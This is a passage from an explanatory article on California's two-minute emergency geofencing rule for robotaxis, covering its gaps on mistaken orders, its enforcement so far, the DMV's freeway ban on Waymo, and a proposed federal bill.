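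In April, CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reported that the bill then included a limit on how many cars one remote operator could monitor. Such a limit would have to allow for a crisis. In the queue example, one worker can easily handle 20 cars on a normal day but only about 11 during a blackout.

The statute also doesn't cover mistaken orders. If a dispatcher entered the wrong junction, Waymo would have two minutes to direct its cars away from a street where nothing had happened, while they could still drive into the real emergency. Even an order for the right place can do harm if it keeps robotaxis away from people who need a ride out of a fire zone. The official must set the duration by "a reasonable assessment of the emergency" and may extend it, but the statute has no procedure for the company to query an order and no exception for one that would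 put passengers at risk. It doesn't explain how an official should withdraw an order early, although it doesn't forbid withdrawal.

The regulation offers some protection against forged orders by requiring companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks and "false vehicle control commands". This doesn't help when a real official issues an order by mistake. The two-minute deadline leaves little time to check, and a company that stops to question an order risks breaking the rule. The law's designers have accepted some wrong orders in exchange for speed, much as the designers of earthquake alerts accept some false alarms.

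### Enforcement since July

There seems to be no public record of an official sending a geofencing message or of the DMV penalising a company for ignoring one. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026), published on an unsigned website, claimed in late July that nobody had yet sent one. That is weak evidence, and officials may have sent messages since then without publicity. Nobody can yet say how quickly a fleet clears a zone in practice.

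The DMV has also acted against Waymo over a different danger, its cars' driving in freeway construction zones. New regulations allow the DMV to restrict a company's fleet size, area, hours or types of road immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". In May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into active construction lanes on Bay Area freeways, and the company temporarily kept its cars off freeways, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). On 17 November, after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports. Waymo then paused all US freeway driving, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar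 Prieto, 2026).

Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews outside the blackout. GrowSF, an advocacy group that generally supports Waymo, cites at least 31 reports by San Francisco firefighters since April 2025 of robotaxis obstructing their work. *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (CarPro, 2026) reports that on 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA publicly warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

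Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a federal version of California's hotline and two-minute rule. Waymo said it supported efforts to standardise how companies work with first responders. Mullin acknowledged that his bill contained no extra money for the training police and fire departments would need to use the new powers.
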